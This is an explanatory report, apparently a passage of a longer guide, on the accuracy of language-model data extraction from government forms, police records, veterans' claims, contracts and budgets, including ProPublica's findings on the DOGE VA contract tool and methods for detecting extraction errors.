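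The most serious mistake the system can make is to miss a discrepancy, because the reviewer then sees "No Verification Needed" and has no reason to look. Marques and colleagues call this a false positive and describe it as rare. The test had about 35 checks per application, which would make 2.8 million checks for the whole programme. Even one miss in a thousand checks would leave about 2,800 discrepancies unexamined.

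Reviewers worked about 20% faster after the system arrived. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, while requests for clarification barely changed, from 2.13 to 2.05 per application. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. But the system arrived when the evaluation was already under way, so the reviewers' growing experience or simpler claims could also explain the change.

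The other system, IExp, helps review small companies' applications for money to expand abroad. These run to more than 50 pages, and the system's tasks involve more judgement than copying. One is to pick out the planned activities that qualify and label each as marketing or organisational. On 764 past applications that people had reviewed without AI, the model's answers matched the reviewers' about 70% of the time. They matched the applicants' more often, which is worrying in a tool meant to help check applicants' claims.

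IExp also writes summaries, but their measured agreement with the reviewers' summaries is misleading. In a test on 50 past applications, the similarity between the two was 0.77, where 1 is the maximum. On 11 applications from the current round, it was 0.99, but those reviewers had the model's summary to work from. They probably kept most of its text, which would happen whether the summary was accurate or they didn't check it closely.

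### Dates and cases in California's police files

The California Police Records Access Project uses language models to organise files that have almost no structure. A 2018 state law opened records of police shootings, other serious uses of force and some kinds of misconduct. Journalists and researchers requested them from nearly 700 agencies and put about 1.5 million pages online in August 2025. At launch, the database covered more than 12,000 cases, and the project was using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, according to Current's *California news coalition launches database of police misconduct records*.

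The police report, coroner's report and prosecutor's letter about one shooting may come from three different agencies. After OCR, language models extract the incident date and type from each file, and staff use these to group the files into cases. The models then extract the date again from the grouped files. Language models also rank search results and look for private details, such as Social Security numbers, so that the project can withhold files that contain them.

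The project checks this work in three ways. Staff read a sample of cases from every year and every type of agency, recorded the dates and case types by hand, and compared them with the models' output, according to the Police Records Access Project site. They also review every case that the software classifies as misconduct. The project then compares its cases with the incidents that agencies report to the state's Department of Justice. Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records* reports that this comparison has revealed thousands of cases that agencies might not otherwise have sent. However, the comparison mainly tests whether the collection is complete, so it could miss a wrong date in a case that is present.

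The project describes these checks but doesn't publish the resulting accuracy. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, worked on the database. In its *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025), Tarak Shah, a data scientist on the project, writes that the team put precision before recall because incorrect output could do so much harm. That choice is easy to defend when a wrong label could associate an officer with misconduct, but people who filter by case type may miss relevant cases as a result.

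At least one wrong date reached the public site. *Police Records Access Project*, a guide to the database by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, mentions a record dated 31 October 2023 whose document gives an incident date of September 2014. The cause is unknown. The model may have picked another date in the file, such as the end of an investigation, or someone may have put the document in the wrong case. The original files are attached, so a reader who opens the record can see the conflict, but someone who searches only for incidents in 2014 won't find the record.

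A newer experiment on the same collection does report error rates, but for finding a page rather than extracting a date. Andrews (2026), in *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely*, looked for the first page of the notice that tells an officer they are under investigation. This page shows when the investigation began and lists the original allegations. When people checked GPT-4o mini's labels for a subset of pages, about 88% were correct, 7% were wrong and 5% were unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also had the page image, agreed with human reviewers on about 91.5% of some 460 pages. Many of the disagreements were over borderline documents, such as notices of discipline, which the model was more likely than people to count as notices of investigation.

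Andrews then used the checked labels to train a tiny conventional program that can read all 2.8 million pages cheaply and pass on only those likely to contain a notice. At the setting suggested for automatic extraction, it found 80.7% of the notices in the test. A language model given only the pages it passed on would not receive the other 19.3%, so a test of that model alone would not count them as omissions. A lower setting found 95.4% of the notices but passed on more irrelevant pages.

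The program gave very low scores to 91.4% of the collection, about 2.6 million pages, and Andrews suggests that a pipeline could reject these without review. No test page that scored this low was a notice. But as with the covenant search, a small test can't rule out a low rate of misses. If even 0.5% of the rejected pages were notices, the pipeline would miss about 13,000. The true number is probably far smaller, because Andrews deliberately chose many test pages that resembled notices.

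### What inspectors found in veterans' claims and tax returns

US inspectors have reported much higher error rates for veterans' claims, but they counted incorrect claims and faulty summaries, not misread fields. In December 2021, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a system that copies blood pressure readings from treatment records onto a summary sheet. A staff member reads the sheet and decides the disability claim. The VA's Office of Inspector General reviewed the system in *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023).

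Military.com's *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023) reports that inspectors found faults in 37% of one batch of 30 sheets and 57% of another, or 28 of the 60 sheets. The faults led to wrong decisions on about 16 of the 60 claims (27%). More than half of the faulty sheets led to a wrong decision, even though a person had read every one.

The sample is small, and a sheet could be deficient because of one missing reading or several wrong ones. The figures are also old. In December 2025, VA OIG closed its recommendation to make the sheets accurate and complete, after the department carried it out.

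A later review covered a system for death benefits, which takes data from documents such as death certificates and produces decisions and letters. Inspectors sampled 150 claims completed between January 2023 and March 2024 and estimated that 83% of about 12,500 automated claims contained an error, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In its summary of what appears to be the same review, VA OIG traces the deficiencies to flawed automation rules and processes. The 83% is therefore not the rate at which the system misread documents, since a system can read a date of death correctly and still apply the wrong rule to it.

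The summary also warns that the deficiencies will recur unless the department fixes them, because the system applies its rules without human involvement. Unlike ReClaim, the system doesn't pass doubtful claims to a reviewer. More accurate extraction would not have helped, because a language model in the same position would have passed correct data to a faulty rule.

The published figures for tax returns measure volume. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) planned to scan all paper-filed individual returns and extract their data by the 2025 filing season, a goal reviewed in the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing* (2026). By May 2025, contractors had scanned only about 5% of the 9.8 million forms received, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS falling behind on paperless processing goals*. FedScoop, citing a review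 by Congress's audit office, reported that the IRS sent 3.7 million paper business returns to outside companies in the 2026 season, more than eight times as many as the year before.

None of these figures gives the share of extracted values that were wrong, and at this scale even a small share matters. If the companies took 50 values from each business return and got 99.9% right, 185,000 values would still be wrong. Automatic checks, such as whether amounts add up, would probably catch some of these errors but could miss a misread address or bank account number.

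### What the published results leave out

Most of these results describe the software's output before a person corrects it. For the public, the important figure is the number of mistakes left in the final decision or record. The blood pressure review is the only case here in which someone traced faulty output to a wrong decision and counted the results. Marques and colleagues could do something similar for Portugal by having a second reviewer check a sample of "No Verification Needed" items in claims the office has already paid.

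Neither Pennsylvania's announcement nor the ReClaim study breaks down errors by language, handwriting or type of job. Nava's service accepts Spanish-language documents and handwritten invoices from people with informal work, who can't upload a standard payslip. If the service rejects these documents more often than others, the people who submit them will have to spend more time proving their income.

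## How reliable is extraction from contracts?

On a form like Tavares's, each fact is next to its label, but a contract can define a sum on page 2 and use it on page 19, and a separate document can change it two years later. Models usually get the parties and the governing law right but make many more mistakes with sums, renewal terms and rare clauses. They also sometimes report that a clause doesn't exist when it does.

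### A payment cap that appears in neither document

In an invented example, a city pays a company called Norvale to clean its schools. The contract has 40 pages, and the two sides later sign a one-page amendment. The city wants to record the yearly payment cap and any clause that lets Norvale raise its prices.

| Where | Text |
|---|---|
| Contract, clause 1 | "Cap" means €180,000 in each calendar year. |
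| Contract, clause 22 | Total payments must not exceed the Cap. |
| Contract, clause 31 | Norvale must carry insurance of at least €500,000. |
| Amendment, clause 2 | From 1 January 2027, the Cap increases by €60,000. |

The cap for 2027 is €240,000. To calculate this, a system has to connect clause 22 with the definition in clause 1, apply the amendment and add the two sums. If it receives only the contract, it will record €180,000, which was the cap before the amendment. It could also copy the €60,000 from the amendment or the €500,000 from the insurance clause. A check that searches the documents for the recorded value would accept any of these wrong amounts but reject €240,000, because that total doesn't appear in them. An invoice from December 2026 still falls under the old cap, so the record also needs a start date for each amount.

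The contract has no clause on price rises, so the correct entry for that field is null. The system has to read all 41 pages to confirm this, because a clause about an "annual review of rates" would count even though it doesn't mention prices.

Amendments can also remove a rule implicitly. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of a construction contract that requires Grade 25 concrete for all permanent structures. An amendment deletes that clause and requires Grade 30 waterproof concrete for permanent underground structures. The contract then sets no grade for permanent structures above ground, unless another clause does. A system that keeps "Grade 25" for those structures would record a requirement that no longer exists.

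Most of the contract tests below cover one contract at a time, so their scores don't measure how well a model combines a contract with amendments from other files. The restated share holdings in ExtractBench Pro tested a similar skill, but within a single file.

### Definitions that the model never receives

Many systems search a contract for passages that seem relevant to a question and send the model only those, which saves money but can leave out the definitions. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) found that the retrieved passages included the definition a question depended on in only 29% to 44% of cases.

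One example is a distribution agreement that requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks". Elsewhere, the agreement limits that word to the names listed in Exhibit A, but the only sign of this narrow meaning in the reporting clause is the capital letter. When GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether the distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list, it answered correctly only when it was given the definition.

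Ordinary words with a special meaning cause more errors than unfamiliar ones. In a test with made-up business vocabularies, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of questions about redefined common words wrong when it didn't have the definitions, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. But on a separate set of 1,244 questions that stated a new meaning for a word, the model used that meaning 99.8% of the time.

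GPT-5.6 Terra had an estimated error rate of 13.2% on questions about real contracts when it wasn't given the definitions. Supplying them fixed only about half the errors. These figures are rough because a model drafted the answer key. When two other models checked 20 of the contract answers, both agreed with the key on only 13.

An office can avoid leaving out definitions by sending the model the whole contract, as in the clause tests below. The results of those tests don't include errors from a search step, so a product that uses one may do worse.

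### When a model reports that there is no clause

The most widely used collection for testing contract extraction is CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published in 2021. It contains 510 commercial contracts from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked the passages that belong to 41 types of clause, such as governing law and caps on liability. CUAD predates ChatGPT, and its early tests used much smaller models. Because the contracts have been public for years, newer models' training data may include them.

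CUAD is useful for testing whether models wrongly say a clause is absent, because most of its questions have no matching clause. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models the full text of 102 CUAD contracts and asked 4,128 questions. The models had to quote the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause", which was the correct answer for 70% of the questions.

In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) ran four other models three times on all 510 contracts, asking about all 41 clause types in one request. The table compares two errors: reporting a clause that is absent and missing one that is present.

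| Model | Tested by | Reported no clause where one existed | Returned a clause where none existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Liu and colleagues | 7.1% | about 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Liu and colleagues | 2.5% | about 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Liu and colleagues | 1.1% | about 49% |
| Qwen3 8B (compressed) | Liu and colleagues | 30.6% | about 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Liu and colleagues | 0% | about 85% |
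| GPT-5.2 | Yadav and Gurugubelli | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yadav and Gurugubelli | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yadav and Gurugubelli | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yadav and Gurugubelli | 18.0% | 7.7% |

Liu and colleagues don't publish the rates in the last column, but the rates can be calculated from two scores they do publish, F1 and F2. F2 is a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. GPT-4.1's scores of 0.641 and 0.672 imply a precision of about 0.60 and a recall of about 0.69. Of every 100 questions, 30 have a clause to find, and the model gets about 21 of those right. At a precision of 0.60, those 21 are about 60% of the clauses it returns, so it also returns about 14 clauses for the 70 questions that have none, or for 20% of those questions.

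Gemma 3 4B never reported a clause as absent when the contract contained it, which Liu and colleagues call an impressive result for a small model. But its F1 was only 0.188, because it returned some text for nearly every question. A vendor could truthfully advertise such a model as never missing a clause, so anyone comparing products needs to know both how often a model misses existing clauses and how often it returns text when there is no relevant clause.

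GPT-4.1's recall of 0.69 also means that it failed on about 31% of the existing clauses. It reported only 7% as missing, and for the rest of the failures it returned text that didn't cover the whole passage the annotators had marked. A lawyer who opens the contract at that place would probably see the full passage, but a database would store the incomplete version.

On average, a CUAD contract contains about 13 of the 41 clause types. At GPT-5.2's rates, a reviewer would get a list that omits one or two of them and includes about three that aren't in the contract. About one in 17 of the model's "not present" answers would be false. The extra clauses are mostly a nuisance if someone reads the list, since a lawyer can look at the quoted passage and reject the clause, but a false "not present" comes with no passage to check.

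A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss many clauses. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest accuracy of the four models that Yadav and Gurugubelli tested, at 89.0%, partly because it often answered "not present", which was usually correct. But when a contract did contain a clause about numbers, such as a cap on liability, the model missed it 52.8% of the time.

### Which clauses go wrong?

In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of around 0.9 for the parties and the governing law, but close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property, and the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing. Those clauses are rare, so each score comes from few examples, but they are the kind a buyer or a public body would most want to know about.

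Yadav and Gurugubelli also checked the content of the clauses the models found and scored 51% to 57% of them as wrong. The error rate was 29% to 35% for dates and durations, 65% to 74% for rights and obligations, and 67% to 74% for numbers. They suggest that models replace unusual amounts with common ones, such as a liability cap of $5 million.

These rates probably overstate how often the models produced false content. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each answer by comparing it with the passage that the annotators had marked. The scoring prompt didn't include the full contract, so the scorer could mark a condition as invented when the model had correctly copied it from the next sentence. Between 62% and 71% of the mismatches concerned scope, meaning the answer covered something broader, narrower or different. Nobody checked the scores against a lawyer's judgment. Dates may also do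 better partly because they are short and leave less room for error than a long clause full of exceptions.

There is some indirect evidence that models favor standard contract terms. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), six models were given 119 recent contracts, each with one clause hidden, and had to pick the missing clause from several options. They were right 87% of the time overall and 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched usual market practice. In the five contracts that all six got wrong, the hidden clause reversed a common default. Because the models had to guess, this doesn't show that they misread clauses they can see, but it suggests that a model might record the usual term when a page is missing or illegible.

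A test with lawyers' own labels gives a better idea of field-by-field accuracy. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used 24 contracts, each labelled by at least two lawyers, with a senior lawyer settling disagreements. The models had to fill 26 fields, including the parties, end date, renewal term and total value. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 0.820, Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.817 and GPT-5.4 had 0.779. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, at 0.902, but about three in ten of its answers were wrong.

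Olava Extract, a smaller model trained on contracts, came first with 0.842. The researchers work for Onit, which makes Olava, and ran each model only once on 24 contracts, so its narrow lead means little. The differences between fields are more informative. Olava scored 0.990 on the parties and 0.977 on the governing law, but 0.571 on the renewal term and 0.457 on how often payments fall due. Most of the other models also did worst on those two fields, and Lincoln and colleagues suspect that the contracts are ambiguous on these points. Sums of money were Olava's weakest category, partly because some had to be converted or added up.

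The test provides little evidence of how well models handle missing clauses. Lincoln and colleagues chose contracts in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 fields, so "not present" was seldom the right answer. A similar choice of fields may partly explain why credit agreements were the easiest documents in Contextual AI's ExtractBench.

### Comparisons with lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared four legal tools with lawyers in February 2025. Law firms supplied the tasks, and the lawyers did them without knowing they were part of a study, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). The extraction part had 30 questions about 29 documents.

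Harvey Assistant scored highest on extraction, at 75.1%, while the lawyers scored 71.1% (Vals AI, *Harvey Assistant*, 2025). Each figure has a margin of error of plus or minus 3.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Vals AI also reports scores of 73.2% for Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and, below the lawyers, 69.2% for Vincent AI (*Vincent AI*, 2025) and 64% for Oliver.

Lawyers could lose points without misreading a contract, so their score of 71.1% doesn't mean that they misread three facts in ten. An automated system compared their answers with reference answers from the law firms, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Lawyers tend to write short answers, which can lose points for leaving out details that the reference answer contains. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a later study of legal research, mentions this as a likely reason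 for low lawyer scores in both studies.

Vendors could also withdraw after seeing their results, although Vals would disclose the withdrawal, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*. LexisNexis withdrew, and told Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the results outdated. The published scores may therefore be somewhat better than those of the market as a whole.

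An average score also doesn't show which mistakes matter. Waisberg (2025), in *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review*, looked at one question about a "most favoured nation" clause, which promises a customer terms at least as good as any other customer's. A company that buys the supplier may have to honour that promise. This clause promised the client access to staff "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer". The lawyer and CoCounsel found the clause, but the other three tools missed it.

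Waisberg then gave the contract to GPT-4o, which replied that it had no "most favoured nation" clauses. Later the same day, with the same prompts, it quoted the right sentence but still concluded that the contract had no explicit clause of this kind. This is only one clause in one contract, and Waisberg runs Zuva, a competing company whose own tool found the clause every time. The example still shows how a model can wrongly report that a clause is missing even when it has the full text. The sentence never uses the words "most favoured nation", and it concerns staff rather than prices.

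There is less evidence on lawyers and models working together. Harvey's *Contract Intelligence Benchmark* reports that lawyers using its review tables beat both lawyers alone and models alone by at least 5%, but this is a vendor's test of its own product.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025, an executive order gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. At the VA, part of this work went to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia had no experience in health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of an AI tool for reviewing contracts the next day, using AI to write some of the code.

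ProPublica, a US nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code and the list of contracts it had flagged, and published its investigation that June. A source who had contacted one of the reporters provided the material, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. ProPublica showed the code to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing, and all of them considered it flawed.

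The tool first extracted basic facts from each contract, then judged whether the VA could do without it. Lavingia called expendable contracts "munchable".

#### Errors in the extracted values

The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the first prompt, which ProPublica had published. The prompt listed ten fields for the model to extract, three of them sums of money: the contract's total value, its value for the 2025 fiscal year, and the remaining obligations. The model was to write "Not found" for any field it couldn't find.

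The code sent only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI already had models that could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so the tool overstated their value almost a thousandfold.

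ProPublica found two causes of wrong values. Sometimes the tool received an outdated version of a contract that listed a much larger sum, so the model could read the page correctly and still give the wrong value, as could a system that never receives Norvale's amendment. In other cases, the model took an unrelated number from the page, which is a wrong-instance error.

Neither cause fully explains why the same figure came up 1,100 times. Many of the documents may have shared a standard passage or a parent agreement containing that sum, in which case the model repeatedly copied a real number into the wrong field. If the number wasn't in the documents, the model made it up, and ProPublica does describe the contract sizes as hallucinated. It isn't clear from the published material which happened.

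Extracting the values was also unnecessary, because accurate figures were already available in public databases such as USASpending, which lists federal contracts. Waldo Jaquith, who used to oversee IT contracting at the Treasury Department, told ProPublica that the team was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

#### The instruction to judge

With the second prompt, the model had to decide whether each contract was munchable, again from the first 10,000 characters. It had to spare "direct patient care" and "necessary consultants", and flag services that were "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care or that staff could easily provide themselves. The prompt included some examples, but no guidance on how to recognise a necessary consultant or which services the VA's own staff had time to take over. More accurate extraction would not have helped,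 because that information isn't in the contracts.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including several for internet service at VA offices. The model's reason in one case was that internet access is far removed from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it. Given the prompt's wording, this was probably not a misreading.

Other results went against the prompt's clear instructions. The prompt listed audits and compliance reviews as exceptions not to flag, but the model flagged many of them as "soft services". This was the model's mistake, although the prompt also included instructions to flag several kinds of administrative service, which may have contributed to the error.

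In one case, the first step returned "Not found" for every field, and the model still classified the contract as munchable. Its stated reason was a lack of evidence of essential medical work. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The "Not found" results correctly indicated that the extraction step had no usable information, but nobody had written a rule to stop the process there.

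The wrong values may not have affected which contracts the tool flagged, because in the published parts of the code, the second prompt contains the opening of the contract rather than the extracted fields. But an incorrect value of $34 million could mislead anyone who used the list to estimate savings or decide which contracts to look at first.

Lavingia's team revised the prompt after looking at earlier results. All the corrections ProPublica found were for contracts the tool had failed to flag, not for contracts it had flagged wrongly. Testing only for missed contracts makes a tool flag more contracts, but doesn't show whether it has become more accurate.

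### The replies and the cancelled contracts

Lavingia accepted that the tool made mistakes and blamed them on a lack of time and suitable technology. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. He also said he handed over a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top and left the decisions to others.

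The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff examined each contract several times before a decision. According to a later statement to ProPublica, the cancellations would not harm veterans' care and would free billions of dollars for it.

It is unclear how thorough that review was. VA employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. But those accounts date from before Lavingia arrived, so they don't show how staff handled the tool's list.

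ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list by June 2025. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, and another was for analysing blood samples. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in total, while Democratic staff of the Senate's veterans committee counted 655. Lawmakers complained that the VA's own lists were incomplete and full of errors.

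These numbers don't show whether the tool influenced the decisions. The VA is known to have cancelled two dozen of the 2,000 flagged contracts, about 1.2%, and 655 of its 76,000 contracts overall, about 0.9%. On the known cases alone, a flagged contract was hardly more likely to end than any other. But two dozen is a minimum, and some of the 655 cancellations may have come before the tool existed. Nobody outside the VA has shown how many flagged contracts it eventually cancelled, who made each decision, or whether anyone relied on a false value. Finding out would require the VA's complete list of cancellations, with dates and reasons.

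### A check for the repeated $34 million

Counting how often each amount appeared in the "total contract value" column would have caught the error. This takes about a minute in a spreadsheet and needs no other data. The count would have shown $34 million listed for 1,100 contracts, which is suspicious because separately negotiated contracts seldom have the same price.

A reviewer who reads one record at a time could easily miss this repetition. $34 million is a believable sum for a single contract with a large hospital supplier, but it is implausible when a thousand contracts have exactly the same value. Some repeated values are legitimate, such as a standard licence fee, so someone would still have to open a few of the contracts to check. If one of them was actually worth $35,000, that would be enough reason to stop and look for the cause.

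The count would have shown how many records, like the one for the ceiling lifts, had no value at all. It would not have supplied the right values, which a comparison with USASpending could have done, and it would have missed outdated contracts that each gave a different wrong sum. It also would not have made the term "munchable" any clearer.

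## Can software detect the errors?

Software can detect many extraction errors, but it often misses wrong values that look ordinary. Fixed checks compare a value with a rule or another source and give a pass or fail. Confidence scores let staff look at the most doubtful values first. Fixed checks cost little and are easy to explain, so it makes sense for an office to start with them.

### Formats, ranges and check digits

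The simplest check is whether a value matches a pattern. In the schema that Colakoglu and colleagues used for registration forms, a filing date must consist of four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, and a registration number may contain only digits.

Checking only that a value fits a pattern misses some errors. In an example from Goh and Mueller, an invoice is dated February 12, 2024, but the model returns "2024-02-31". That date fits the pattern but doesn't exist, so software needs a calendar check to reject it. The model also returns the total as 1530.50 instead of $1,530.00, an error no format rule would catch.

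Range limits catch bigger mistakes. If Tavares's yearly rent of €8,910 ends up in the monthly field, an upper limit of €3,000 will catch it. Catching a rent misread as €142.50 would also take a lower limit, but that limit would flag correct rents that are very low.

Some numbers have a built-in check. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, uses the one in international bank account numbers (IBANs). The issuing bank chooses two of the digits so that the whole number, after a fixed rearrangement, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Misreading any single digit changes the remainder, so the check catches every error of that kind. But the check still passes if the model copies a valid IBAN belonging to the wrong person, such as the landlord's instead of the tenant's.

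Software can also check fields against each other. Another of the bank's rules is that the net amount plus tax on an invoice must equal the gross amount. If the model reads a tax of 190 as 160, the amounts don't add up, though this doesn't show which of the three is wrong.

### Totals in the Karnataka budget

Budgets contain many such sums, because small items add up to subtotals, which add up to larger totals. Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used these sums to check data from the 2020–21 budget documents of the Indian state of Karnataka. They had no ground truth to compare the data with.

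The seven volumes have 1,054 pages, and many tables run over several pages. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each page as an image, together with the data it had extracted from the page before, so that it could continue a table. Software then ran two kinds of numerical check. The first added up the smallest spending items and compared the sum with the total printed one level higher. The second compared totals for the same spending category from two tables.

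| Check | Number of checks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest items add up to the next total | 1,634 | 1,304 (80%) |
| Two tables give the same total | 677 | 648 (96%) |
| All | 2,311 | 1,952 (84%) |

A failed check shows staff where to look. In the first volume, one check failed on the line "Total 09" on page 3. Of the line's four columns, the sums were right for the 2018–19 accounts and the 2020–21 budget but wrong for both sets of 2019–20 figures. Someone can compare those two columns with the page in a few minutes, and a researcher who needs only the 2020–21 budget can ignore the problem.

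The 84% is the share of checks that passed. The share of correct figures is probably much higher, because one wrong figure is enough to fail a check that covers many. If each check in the first group covered 20 figures and errors were independent, a pass rate of 80% would mean that about 99% of the figures were right. Mistakes in the printed budget could also cause checks to fail.

Passing a sum check doesn't prove that everything is right either. If the model swaps the amounts for salaries and travel within one group, the total stays the same. Sums also don't test the names of the items, so Aggarwal and colleagues compared how different tables arrange the same spending categories. The arrangements matched exactly in 74% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the volume.

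### Registers and source passages

Outside records can reveal errors that can't be detected from the document alone. In the Bangladeshi land-record system described in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, staff compare owners' names with national identity records. The system doesn't extract location fields, such as village and district, because clerks often wrote them inconsistently or left them off the index pages. When the model had to read these fields, only 7.6% of pages were entirely correct. The office already knows which register it is scanning, so it now takes the location from a catalogue, and 86.8% of pages are entirely correct.

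If there is no register, software can at least test whether a value comes from the document. One method is to have the model quote the passage that supports each value and then search the document for the quotation. If the quotation isn't there, that is a strong sign that the value is invented, but even a real quotation may not support the value.

Searching for the value itself works similarly. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested this on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the OCR text of 800 shop receipts. The test was hard, and only 49% of the values counted as correct. The software found a source for 61% of the values. The published figures imply that about 63% of those values were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. Values found on the receipt were therefore more reliable, but more than a third of them were still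 wrong.

Short values are a particular problem because they match by accident. If the model invents a 0 for the number of Tavares's children, a search will find a 0 in his date of birth. Gurram reduces this effect by dividing the strength of a match by the number of places the value appears, so a match for a "2" that appears eight times counts an eighth as much.

### Errors that pass every check

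| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Broken output, impossible dates, a yearly rent in the monthly field | Wrong values of the right type and a plausible size |
| Check digits | A misread digit in an account number | A valid account number that belongs to someone else |
| Agreement between fields | Swapped dates, an amount that breaks a sum | Errors in unrelated fields |
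| Totals in a table | Misread amounts, skipped rows | Amounts swapped between rows, wrong labels |
| Outside register | Misspelled names, misread reference numbers | Facts that the register doesn't hold |
| Search in the document | Most invented values | Values from the wrong place, characters the OCR misread |

Suppose Tavares's lease mentions a deposit of €900 and the model enters it as his monthly rent. The amount has the right format, is plausible as a rent, and appears in the lease. The software has no total or register to compare it with, so the amount passes every check.

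A false blank also passes fixed checks because there is no value to test, unless the office makes the field compulsory. A rent figure that wrongly includes heating passes too if that amount appears in the letter. These are common kinds of error with capable models, so fixed checks can't be the only protection.

### Token probabilities

A confidence score can flag a value as doubtful even if it breaks no rule. To be useful, the scores must be lower for wrong values than for correct ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

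The most direct way to score an extracted value is to use the probability that the model assigns to each token as it writes. Suppose that each character is one token and the 4 in Tavares's rent of 742.50 is smudged. The model gives the 4 a probability of 60% and every other character 99%. The average is about 93%, which looks fairly safe, and the first token's probability is 99%. Only the lowest probability, 60%, makes the problem obvious.

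The Bangladeshi system uses the lowest token probability in a field for this reason. For the record number on index pages, the lowest probability had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.60 for the probability of the first token, because the misread digit is often not the first. If every field on a page reaches 0.99 and no fixed check fails, staff only check the page quickly. In the test of the probability rule, 2,702 pages qualified, about 53% of the total. Of these, 19 (0.7%) contained an error, compared with 13% of all pages.

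The rule works less well for long text. A description of the owners has about 150 characters, and one doubtful character can lower the score. Only 0.6% of these descriptions reached 0.99, so almost all still need a full review.

This model had been trained on the same type of page, and its typical mistake was to confuse two similar digits. Token probabilities are well suited to detecting that kind of error. They are less useful for detecting wrong-instance errors, because a model can assign a high probability to every digit of the €900 deposit even when the deposit is the wrong amount to extract. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that token probabilities from general models hardly separate good extractions from bad ones at the cut-offs an office would use, because nearly everything scores high.

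Some providers also don't reveal the probabilities. In *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, a post for Cleanlab, Goh and Mueller (2025) note that they could not get probabilities from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and that Anthropic's models don't offer them.

### Asking the model, or running it again

The simplest method, which works with any model, is to ask it how confident it is in each value it extracts. When Jin and colleagues tried this with two models on invoices and advertising order forms, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.74. At the lower end, the stated confidence was almost useless. Claude Sonnet 5 reached about 0.85 on Gurram's receipts, so how well the method works depends on the model and the documents.

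Software can also extract the data from the same document several times and count how often the answers agree. This reveals uncertain readings but not mistakes that the model makes every time. In the bank's study, five runs gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.73, no better than asking once, and cost five times as much.

Repeated runs have performed better in other tests. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared six scoring methods on eight datasets with open models, and repeated runs gave the best ranking on seven of them. The exception was the dataset closest to form extraction, the only one in which models filled JSON fields. On that dataset, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for repeated runs.

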